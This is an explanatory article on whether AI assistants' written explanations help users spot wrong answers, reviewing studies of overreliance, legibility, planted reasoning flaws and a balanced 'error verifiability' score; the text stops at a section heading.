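# Training AI assistants to explain their reasoning so that users can find its errors

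## What does it mean for an explanation to help a user find errors?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually give reasons along with their answers. A student might get a worked solution to a math problem, and a doctor might get an argument for a diagnosis. These reasons can help people judge an answer, but they can also make a wrong answer easier to believe. Researchers in machine learning and human–computer interaction have tried to measure which happens, and to change how assistants explain themselves so that mistakes are easier to see.

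### What an assistant is, and what its user sees

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. An assistant is a language model trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Most leading assistants now write working text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In it, the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops what fails. This improves its results on mathematics, programming and other tasks that take several steps.

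Users rarely see the chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, and newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless developers ask for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy of withholding the raw text and providing a summary on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini returns only the final output by default. But *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as showing raw reasoning in March 2026.

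Perhaps few people read a model's raw reasoning. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, as saying that only a very small share of people read the model's thoughts in the Gemini app. Kilpatrick was defending Google's decision to hide them, but his claim is believable because raw reasoning is hard to read. When Chen and colleagues gave nine experienced users a chain of thought with errors in it, several complained that it was too long and that they could not trace conclusions back to premises. They wanted a shorter version with the assumptions and turning points highlighted.

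The explanation, meaning the reasoning an assistant shows to support its answer, is what matters to most users. It may differ a good deal from the assistant's hidden working.

### Two ways of scoring an answer

After training a model on plain text, developers shape it into an assistant largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from two quite different sources.

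One approach uses human judgement. People compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer, so it can score new answers without human raters. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The other is a check that a program can run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this kind of training, gives the typical cases: the program tests whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) puts the simplest version in a formula. If $y$ is the model's final response and $y^*$ the known answer, the reward is

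$$r = \mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\},$$

which is 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not. The model usually writes a chain of thought first, but nothing in the formula refers to it. Checks of this sort suit mathematics and programming. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that they capture only a narrow notion of quality, so developers still need human ratings for subjective tasks.

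Neither correctness scores nor human raters' scores ordinarily reward an explanation for exposing a mistake. A correct answer gets a score of 1 whether the explanation above it is clear or muddled. A rater who misses an error may well prefer the smoother of two explanations that contain it. Developers could ask raters to reward explanations that are easy to check, but this would take raters more time.

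### One wrong answer, explained twice

A farmer is putting up a straight fence 60 metres long, with a post at each end and posts every 5 metres in between. Each post costs £8. How much do the posts cost? The answer is £104, since the fence has twelve gaps and therefore thirteen posts. Suppose that an assistant answers £96, and explains itself like this:

> To find the total cost, we need the number of posts and the price of each post. The posts stand every 5 metres along the 60-metre fence and cost £8 each, so the farmer will pay £96 in all.

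Or suppose that it gives the same answer with this explanation:

> 60 ÷ 5 = 12, so the fence has 12 gaps. I am assuming there are as many posts as gaps, which makes 12 posts. 12 × £8 = £96. I am least sure of the number of posts, because the posts at the two ends might change the count.

The first explanation is pleasant to read and almost all of it is true, but it leaves out the number of posts, the one figure that is wrong. A suspicious reader could divide £96 by £8 to recover the 12, but would then have to notice unaided that 12 is the number of gaps, which more or less means solving the problem again.

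The second explanation gives the reader a claim small enough to test, that there are as many posts as gaps. The reader can sketch a 10-metre fence and see that it has two gaps but three posts, so the claim is false. The 60-metre fence therefore needs thirteen posts, and the bill is £104. The reader did not have to know the answer beforehand or have any view about how reliable the assistant is.

If the 60-metre fence instead runs in a closed loop around a pond, it has exactly as many posts as gaps, and £96 is correct. The first explanation could accompany this right answer word for word and be just as convincing, so it cannot help anyone tell the right answer from the wrong one. The assumption in the second explanation fails for the straight fence and holds for the loop, so a reader who tests it will reject the wrong answer and accept the right one. An explanation helps a user find errors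 when checking it lets them tell right answers from wrong ones in this way. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls this property error verifiability and proposes a formal measure of it.

The example is favorable because the assistant expresses doubt about the right step. If it had expressed doubt about the multiplication, it would have sent the reader to the wrong place. A sketch also can't expose every error. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. Its reasoning gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then correctly sets out to subtract 1992 from 2025. Checking the subtraction would not reveal the error, but a reader who can see the date can look it up.

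### Persuasive, legible, faithful and correct

People may praise an explanation because it convinces its reader, is easy to check, gives a true account of where the answer came from, or is right. These qualities are easy to confuse, but the fence example shows that each can occur without the other three.

| Property | Meaning | A case with this property and none of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | The reader finds it convincing | A smooth paragraph in support of £96 that leaves out the post count and makes a guess look like a calculation |
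| Legible | The reader can check it easily | Three short lines in support of £96 with a false step that anyone can spot, when the assistant had in fact copied the figure from a similar problem |
| Faithful | It reflects what produced the answer | A full printout of the model's internal arithmetic on the way to £96, which nobody can follow |
| Correct | Its statements are true and its steps are valid | A sound proof of £104 in notation that the farmer cannot read, when the assistant had in fact recalled the answer from memory |

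Many papers use "plausible" for what is labelled "persuasive" in the table. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct or matches the model's reasoning. Plausibility therefore depends on the audience. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson of a medical explanation in which a doctor would see flawed reasoning or invented content.

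Legibility also depends on the reader, and it is easy to confuse with readability. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call reasoning legible if it is "clear and easy to check", which requires that the reader understand it well enough to spot any error. By that standard, the first fence explanation is readable but not very legible. In their experiments, they measured legibility by how accurately people judged solutions under a time limit, which they describe as only one of many possible measures.

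Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility from an account of how the model reasoned, and say that an output can have either without the other. Faithfulness concerns the account of the model's reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a practical test: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, if the assistant really does equate posts with gaps, it should also give one post too few for a straight fence of 80 metres. A faithful explanation can therefore accurately describe bad reasoning. There is a good deal of evidence on the separate question of how often current models' explanations are faithful.

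Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to take conflicting positions on whether users need faithful explanations to catch errors. They propose that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to examine, which are valuable because they reveal assumptions and uncertainties. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Each position seems partly right, for different cases. When the whole argument is on the page, as with the fence, the reader can test it regardless of where it came from. But when an assistant reports that it consulted a patient's records or ran a program, the reader depends on that report being true.

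### Overreliance, and why distrust does not cure it

A merely persuasive explanation can lead to overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who adopts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The doctor overrelies if the diagnosis is mistaken. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to handing an AI a decision that it should not make. It also stresses that overreliance is a behavior, distinct from the trust people feel, since somebody short of time may act on advice from a system they do not much trust.

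The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting correct output. Appropriate reliance avoids both failures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, adopt a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

Making people more suspicious tends not to fix overreliance. Suppose an assistant answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. As Zhu and colleagues observe, a user who accepts everything gets 90 right answers without reading a single explanation. Now suppose a general warning makes the user reject 30 of the 100 answers. The warning gives no clue about which answers are wrong, so on average 27 of the 30 will be right and 3 will be wrong. False acceptances, the wrong answers that the user takes to be right, fall from 10 to 7, but the user also raises 27 false alarms by rejecting correct answers.

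If this user can solve 70% of such questions alone, reworking the 30 rejected answers yields 21 right ones. With the 63 right answers among the 70 accepted, the total is 84, compared with 90 if the user had accepted everything. A user who rejected only the 10 wrong answers would finish with 97. Rejecting answers indiscriminately helps only users who are more accurate alone than the assistant is, and there are fewer of them as models improve.

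Underreliance also happens outside arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues describe "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether, sometimes because they have seen it make a mistake. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use conversational agents to search for information, calls underreliance understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance, and cites earlier work in which it persisted even when the models gave explanations. Better models are only a partial solution. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a more capable system makes fewer errors, but its outputs look more convincing and the remaining errors are harder to detect.

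### Whether assistants can learn it, and how anyone would know

It is not yet clear whether developers can train an assistant to explain itself in the second way on problems where nobody has planted the error. The usual training scores do not reward such explanations, and Kirchner and colleagues found that training for correct answers alone could make solutions harder to check. They had some success with a score based on a smaller model's judgments of the solutions, but they worked with grade-school mathematics, where the right answers were already known. Zhu and colleagues still list training directly for error verifiability as an open problem.

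To test whether such training worked, experimenters have to include answers they know to be wrong, and count how often users reject right answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones. Asking users whether they like an explanation mostly measures persuasion, and the share of right answers measures the assistant's accuracy, not users' ability to find its errors. Suitable studies are scarce. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. The interventions in those studies improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so there is even less evidence about doctors, engineers and other experts who would check an assistant's reasoning as part of their work.

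## Why do explanations often make people accept wrong answers?

Mixed results like these predate chatbots. In the usual experiment, a program recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but the program was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of fake hotel reviews in which people working alone were 51% accurate, the program was 87% accurate, and people with the program's help were 75% accurate. Those people would have done better by accepting every recommendation, so an explanation could raise accuracy just by making people defer to the program more often.

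To rule this out, Bansal and colleagues chose questions that people and the program answered about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The program was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants with AI help saw the program's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words that had influenced the program. For logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared.

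On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate, those who saw only the program's recommendation and confidence were 89% accurate, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were 88% accurate. Adding explanations to the recommendation and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more likely to agree with it, so the averages combine higher accuracy when the program was right with lower accuracy when it was wrong.

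Book reviews were an exception. When the program was wrong about a review, explaining its answer improved accuracy by 5% over showing its confidence alone. Most people working alone were right about the reviews the program got wrong, and participants learned the correct answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed a few obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the program less. This is a guess, since the tasks also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that explanations don't necessarily mislead people who can already see the error.

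### The effort of checking

Many researchers attribute these results to mental shortcuts, such as taking the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence or fixating on the first answer seen. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is more of a choice, in which people weigh, not always consciously, the effort of checking against what they would gain from a right answer. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the explanations in most earlier experiments were this hard to check. For example, checking an argument about a reading passage requires reading the passage.

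They tested the idea by giving 731 people mazes to solve. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended the correct one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the recommended exit. If the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. The researchers expected a benefit in medium mazes but did not find one. The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, where following a colored line is much quicker than solving the maze. When the researchers gave the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as those who had no explanation. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.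 In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

These are some of the clearest cases of explanations reducing overreliance, but mazes are unusually favorable. The researchers gave every wrong answer a visible fault, which a chatbot's wrong answer may not have. The blue path is even further from ordinary use, because a system that could mark its own illegal move could have avoided making it.

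### Whether there is anything to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) focuses more on what the explanation contains. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommended answer. Their model is a class of computing problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to find but are quick to check. Mazes and some factual questions are also easier to check than to solve. For example, if a program says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm the answer.

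In a contrasting example, a program wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible, so studying the highlighted words won't reveal the error. Most explanations in the older research were similar, showing which words or figures had influenced the program. Such an explanation can give plausible grounds for a wrong answer, or grounds so poor that a careful reader may reject a right one. A reader who rightly suspects an error still has to solve the problem from scratch.

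Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies, which records whether people and program together did better than either alone. By their classification, the explanation allowed verification in five of the tasks, and the combination did better in all five. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, it did better, but it also did so without explanations. The perfect split is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves when the results were already known, and deciding whether an explanation "enables verification" takes some judgment. The maze experiment is also one of the five successes, so it supports both accounts.

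Fok and Weld also object to counting every accepted wrong answer as a failure. When an AI is far more accurate than the person using it, accepting its answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, so they would judge the person's strategy instead of the outcome. On the cost–benefit account, people likewise have less reason to check answers as assistants get more accurate, because each check is less likely to find an error.

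### Explanations written by a chatbot

A chatbot's explanation is usually a fluent argument for its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect whether people accept the answer. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants ended up agreeing with Theta.

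| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

In the first column, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The changes along each row are more informative. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more so with right ones. People rated the justification at 5.52 out of 7 when the explained answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so they apparently saw no difference in quality. Explanations also made them less curious. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question for 65% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanations or sources, but for only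 28% when they saw an explanation.

Sources had the better effect, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) takes this as evidence that features that make checking easier work differently from features that make an answer look more authoritative. However, most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened one got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, but people who open sources may be more careful anyway. The links were also real and relevant, which is not always true of a chatbot's citations. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of their benefit on wrong answers.

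Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it listed Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Because only three questions had inconsistent explanations, something else about those questions might account for the gap. Still, most people accepted these answers, even though a reader needed no outside knowledge to see that 213 million is about half of 430 million.

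### Which flaws readers notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in a model's reasoning. Each of their 800 participants saw a single item: a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether something in it was morally acceptable, and a verdict. The researchers had a model write the reasoning, checked that it was sound, then left some of it intact and damaged the rest in one of three ways. They deleted a step on which the verdict depended, reversed a claim so that it contradicted the rest, or inserted a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants first answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, each from 1 to 7.

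The scenarios came from a benchmark in which human annotators had labelled each one acceptable or unacceptable. Park and colleagues prepared two versions of each scenario, one with a verdict that matched the label and one with a verdict that did not. The table gives the share of participants who reported an error.

| Reasoning | All participants | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
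|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Missing steps were by far the hardest flaw to notice. Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but an argument with a missing step may still read smoothly. The first fence explanation was misleading in this way because it never stated the number of posts. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have supplied the missing step themselves and thought it too obvious to mention, and it seems harsh to call that a mistake.

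Language models had the same difficulty. A model acting as judge caught 31% of the omissions when asked the same general question as the human participants. When the researchers gave it definitions of the three kinds of error, it caught 79%, with no more false alarms on sound reasoning. When told specifically to look for missing premises, it caught 90% but also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning. The human participants got only the general question, so it is unclear whether they would improve as much if they knew what to look for. This would be worth testing because omissions were also the most common flaw that a model judge found in unaltered reasoning from six models.

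### Agreement and a confident tone

Participants who missed a planted flaw rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 on average, close to the 4.21 for sound reasoning. Those who reported an error gave 3.30. Trust was also higher among those who missed the flaw, at 3.12 compared with 1.99. We can't determine from these figures alone whether agreeing with a verdict makes people read less carefully or whether finding an error makes them disagree.

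The last two columns of the table are better evidence, since the researchers chose which verdict each person saw. People reported more errors when the verdict went against the benchmark label, even in sound reasoning. The gap in reported errors between flawed and sound reasoning changed little. For contradictions, it was 51 percentage points when the verdict matched the label and 55 when it didn't; for missing steps, it was 27 and 21. So an unwelcome verdict seems to have made people readier to report errors without making them much better at telling good reasoning from bad. Users are probably least likely to question an assistant's reasoning when they like its conclusion.

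Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" or confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages are too low to be averages over flawed reasoning alone, so they seem to include reports about sound reasoning. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. However, the effect was largest for missing steps, where readers most needed help.

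This experiment on moral questions can show which planted flaws people notice, because a deleted step is missing whichever verdict is right, and reviewers confirmed the intended flaw in 95.8% of the items they sampled. It can't show that people accepted wrong answers, because the benchmark labels record what annotators thought, and a participant may have had good reasons of their own for agreeing with a badly argued verdict. People also come to moral questions with opinions, which they may not have about a tax rule or a drug dose. And because the researchers asked directly about errors, people may well notice fewer when they read an assistant's answer in ordinary use.

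### Where the two accounts suggest different remedies

If people accept wrong answers mainly because checking explanations takes effort, designers should make explanations quicker to check and give people more reason to check them. But this will often be useless if the main problem is that explanations lack the information needed to judge the answer. Paying someone to study the highlighted praise in the film review would not make that praise a better guide to the reviewer's verdict. The explanation would have to include something that settles whether the answer is right, such as a quotation from a trusted source or the case for the rival answer.

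Fok and Weld propose an experiment that could help separate these ideas, though they did not run it. People must say which of a maze's three exits is nearest. A highlighted path to the recommended exit is easy to follow but does not show whether another exit is closer, so Fok and Weld predict that it will not help, but that showing the shortest path to each exit will. One could add a large reward for correct answers. If Fok and Weld are right, the reward should help people who see only one path mainly by getting them to solve the maze themselves.

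Existing experiments give some support to each account. In the maze experiments, written directions and a highlighted path contained the same information, but only the highlighted path reduced overreliance, so effort matters even when people can verify an answer. But Bansal and colleagues paid people for accuracy, with a bonus on the review tasks that they could not earn by copying the program, and explanations still misled them on beer reviews. Making people think harder is only a partial solution. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that cognitive forcing (designs that compel people to stop and think) has also made people accept fewer correct recommendations. Raw chains of thought probably take too much effort to check and give too little information to verify an answer. They are long, and some of the experienced users Chen and colleagues interviewed had to search the web to check a step.

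A more recent experiment complicates the verifiability account. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, few of which they could solve themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. With no explanation, people accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. An argument in favor of the answer raised these figures to 74% and 58%. The model's raw reasoning raised acceptance of right answers to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%, a better result than the paper's abstract suggests.

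People did best at rejecting wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against, accepting 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format improved both figures, but in their data a summary of the reasoning also improved both, by less (66% and 51%). If the result holds up, an explanation can help people who have little ability to verify the answer, which Fok and Weld would not lead us to expect. But each group had only 25 people, so each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, and a drop from 54% to 47% in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance. Bansal and colleagues had tested a similar format on far more people, presenting the case for the program's second choice as well as its first, and found no significant difference in overall accuracy.

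## How can one measure whether an explanation exposes errors?

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A reader who accepts everything judges 80% of the answers correctly, and so does a reader who catches 10 of the 20 wrong answers but rejects 10 of the 80 right ones. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these readers, although only the second found any errors.

Researchers still report the accuracy of people's final decisions more often than any other measure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported it, 13 measured how often people accepted wrong advice, and eight measured how often they rejected right advice. A score that combines responses to right and wrong advice can also rise without people catching more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combined several kinds of data, explanations raised overall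 appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

Reporting false acceptances and false alarms separately avoids this problem, but the two rates don't show what the explanation contributed. A reader may reject a wrong answer because the explanation exposed the error or because they already knew the right answer.

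### A score with four equal parts

Zhu and colleagues' balanced score accounts for how well readers can judge an answer without the explanation. A reader first sees only a question and the assistant's answer, and judges whether the answer is right. The same reader, or a comparable one, then judges the answer with the explanation. Answers fall into four groups according to whether they are right and whether the reader judged them correctly without the explanation. The score is the share of correct judgments with the explanation in each group, averaged across the four groups.

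In symbols, let $G$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $c_0$ be 1 if the judgment from the answer alone is correct, and $c_j$ be 1 if the judgment with the explanation is correct. Then

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{G \in \{0,1\}}\;\sum_{c_0 \in \{0,1\}} \mathbb{E}\left[c_j \mid G, c_0\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[c_j \mid G, c_0]$ is the average of $c_j$ within one cell.

Suppose readers see only the 100 answers from the earlier example, without explanations, and accept 60 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The table gives made-up counts of correct judgments for a reader who accepts every answer, readers of merely persuasive explanations, and readers of explanations they can check.

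| Answer, and judgment without explanation | Answers | Accepts everything | Persuasive explanations | Checkable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 60 | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Right, rejected | 20 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong, rejected | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong, accepted | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **Plain accuracy** | | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| **Balanced score** | | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The reader who accepts everything is always correct in two cells and never in the other two, so their score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. A reader who rejects everything, or who ignores the explanations and repeats every earlier judgment, also scores 0.5.

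A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the explanations helped. A reader who judges every answer afresh each time and has an 80% chance of being correct, whatever the explanation contains, would score about 0.8 even with blank explanations. The score is therefore most useful for comparing different explanations of the same answers, judged by the same readers.

### Model judges and student readers

Filling four cells takes many judgments, so Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) as readers. To check whether these models judge as people do, they recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test. The students judged solutions to 40 competition mathematics problems, with at most four minutes for each and no scratch paper or calculators. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight others with explanations.

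The students were correct 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each condition had roughly 144 judgments, so the difference is about four judgments. There is no sign that the explanations helped and little evidence that they did harm. The students could evidently judge most of the answers unaided, which left little room for explanations to improve their accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between models and students with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

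| What the model judge had | Agreement with students | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, instant verdict | 0.065 | 55.0% |
| Answer only, brief reasoning first | 0.481 | 85.0% |
| Answer and explanation, instant verdict | 0.501 | 84.8% |
| Answer and explanation, brief reasoning first | 0.488 | 90.8% |

The top row looks worse than it should because the researchers chose the 40 items so that instant verdicts would be correct on about half of them. This almost guaranteed poor accuracy and probably lowered agreement too. For the rest of the study, the researchers let the judges reason when shown only the answer but required instant verdicts when shown the explanation, because the judges agreed best with the students under these settings.

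This choice is the weakest part of the method. A judge that has recognized an answer as wrong may later accept it, either because the explanation was persuasive or because the judge no longer had room to reason. The score counts both as failures of the explanation. Real readers may also think less when given an explanation, which would make the mismatch realistic, but agreement of 0.501 versus 0.488 is far too small a difference to establish that.

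Agreement of about 0.5 is also only moderate, and other work suggests caution about model judges. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three models and three people rated how comprehensive pieces of legal reasoning were. The models agreed with one another much more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect), but each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the people's average. Some of that weakness must be due to the people agreeing so little, since their average can't be very reliable. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two model judges gave closely matching ratings of how trustworthy explanations were, but no judge's ratings correlated significantly with those from a user study.

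Both of those studies collected quality ratings, which have no answer key. Zhu and colleagues asked judges whether an answer was right, so they could at least check the judges' accuracy. But models may agree because they share blind spots, and their agreement is poor evidence that a person would notice the same error.

### More accurate models, less visible errors

Zhu and colleagues used these judges to test seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MATH500 has competition problems, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro have academic exam questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that tend to draw confident but false answers.

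Zhu and colleagues also tested two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, on four of the benchmarks after successive stages of training. One stage, preference training, teaches a model to favor answers that raters prefer. It raised Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.9% to 82.2%. But among the wrong answers that judges had accepted without an explanation, the share they rejected after reading one fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. They suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, including the wrong ones, which removes cues that could reveal errors.

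The full results are more mixed than this example suggests. For both models, preference training lowered the balanced score on GSM8K and raised it on the other three benchmarks. In all eight comparisons, the judges became more likely to accept right answers that they had doubted, and less likely to reject wrong answers that they had caught without help. The explanations seem to have become more convincing whether or not the answer was right, which helps judges with right answers but hurts them with wrong ones. An average over the four cells can hide this, so it helps to report each cell separately.

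Zhu and colleagues conclude that training after the initial text-prediction stage barely changes error verifiability, but their tables show the balanced score rising by 0.05 to 0.13 in all eight comparisons of models before and after this training. Most of the rise comes from right answers, so it does little to help users find errors, but it is as large as the gains from the remedies they propose.

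The more accurate of the seven models usually had lower balanced scores. On GSM8K, Tulu was 88.2% accurate and scored 0.788, while DeepSeek-V3 was 95.9% accurate and scored 0.569. Of the DeepSeek answers that judges correctly rejected without an explanation, they still rejected only 26% after reading one.

This is worrying, but it doesn't show that stronger models explain themselves worse. Their remaining mistakes tend to be on harder questions, where a small judge may miss the error however well the model explains its reasoning. The scores can also depend heavily on very few mistakes. DeepSeek was right on 98.5% of MATH500, so half of its score there depends on the 1.5% it got wrong. And Llama 4 Maverick had the best score on MATH500 despite being more than 90% accurate. All seven models are well behind today's leading assistants, so the size of the effect may have changed.

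### Rewriting the explanation of a fixed answer

Zhu and colleagues got cleaner comparisons by keeping each answer and rewriting only its explanation. They tried several methods on answers from three small models. The table gives the range of changes in the balanced score.

| Rewriting | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of style only | −0.080 to −0.015 | −0.017 to +0.030 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
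| Comparing alternative solutions | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Outside fact-checking | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

None of the changes of style (numbered steps, formal prose and a shorter version without repetition) helped consistently. This is fair evidence that rearranging the same information does not help a model judge. It is much weaker evidence about people, who may skip a long explanation that a model would read to the end.

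Selective hedging also failed, because the models' confidence often did not identify their wrong answers. The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence, using three different measures, and rewrote the least confident portion to sound unsure. If low confidence had identified the wrong answers, hedging only that portion should have worked best. Instead, in most settings, the best result came from hedging every answer or none, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

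A method called reflect-and-rephrase worked for mathematics. A model compares the original solution with several alternative solutions and writes down where they disagree and which steps look doubtful. It then rewrites the explanation to make those doubts clear, without changing the final answer or mentioning the alternatives. On Tulu's GSM8K answers, this raised the share of previously accepted errors that judges caught from 42.4% to 60.6%.

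The method did not help with factual questions. On TruthfulQA, it made judges less likely to reject wrong answers for all three models, perhaps because the alternatives often repeated the same misconception. For these questions, Zhu and colleagues used oracle-rephrase. A small model lists the claims in an explanation, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) marks each claim as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the small model inserts visible notes beside the doubtful ones. With these notes, judges on MMLU caught 50.9% of the errors they had previously accepted in Llama's answers, up from 29.3%.

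Both methods add information that the original explanation lacked, which fits Fok and Weld's view that readers need something to check against. But a judge who reads a note that a claim is false can reject the answer without checking anything. And an assistant that has good evidence against its own answer should usually change it, whereas these methods keep the answer fixed so that only the explanation varies. The results therefore show that warnings based on outside evidence can help, but not whether an assistant can make its errors visible without such evidence.

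### Starting from the person's own answer

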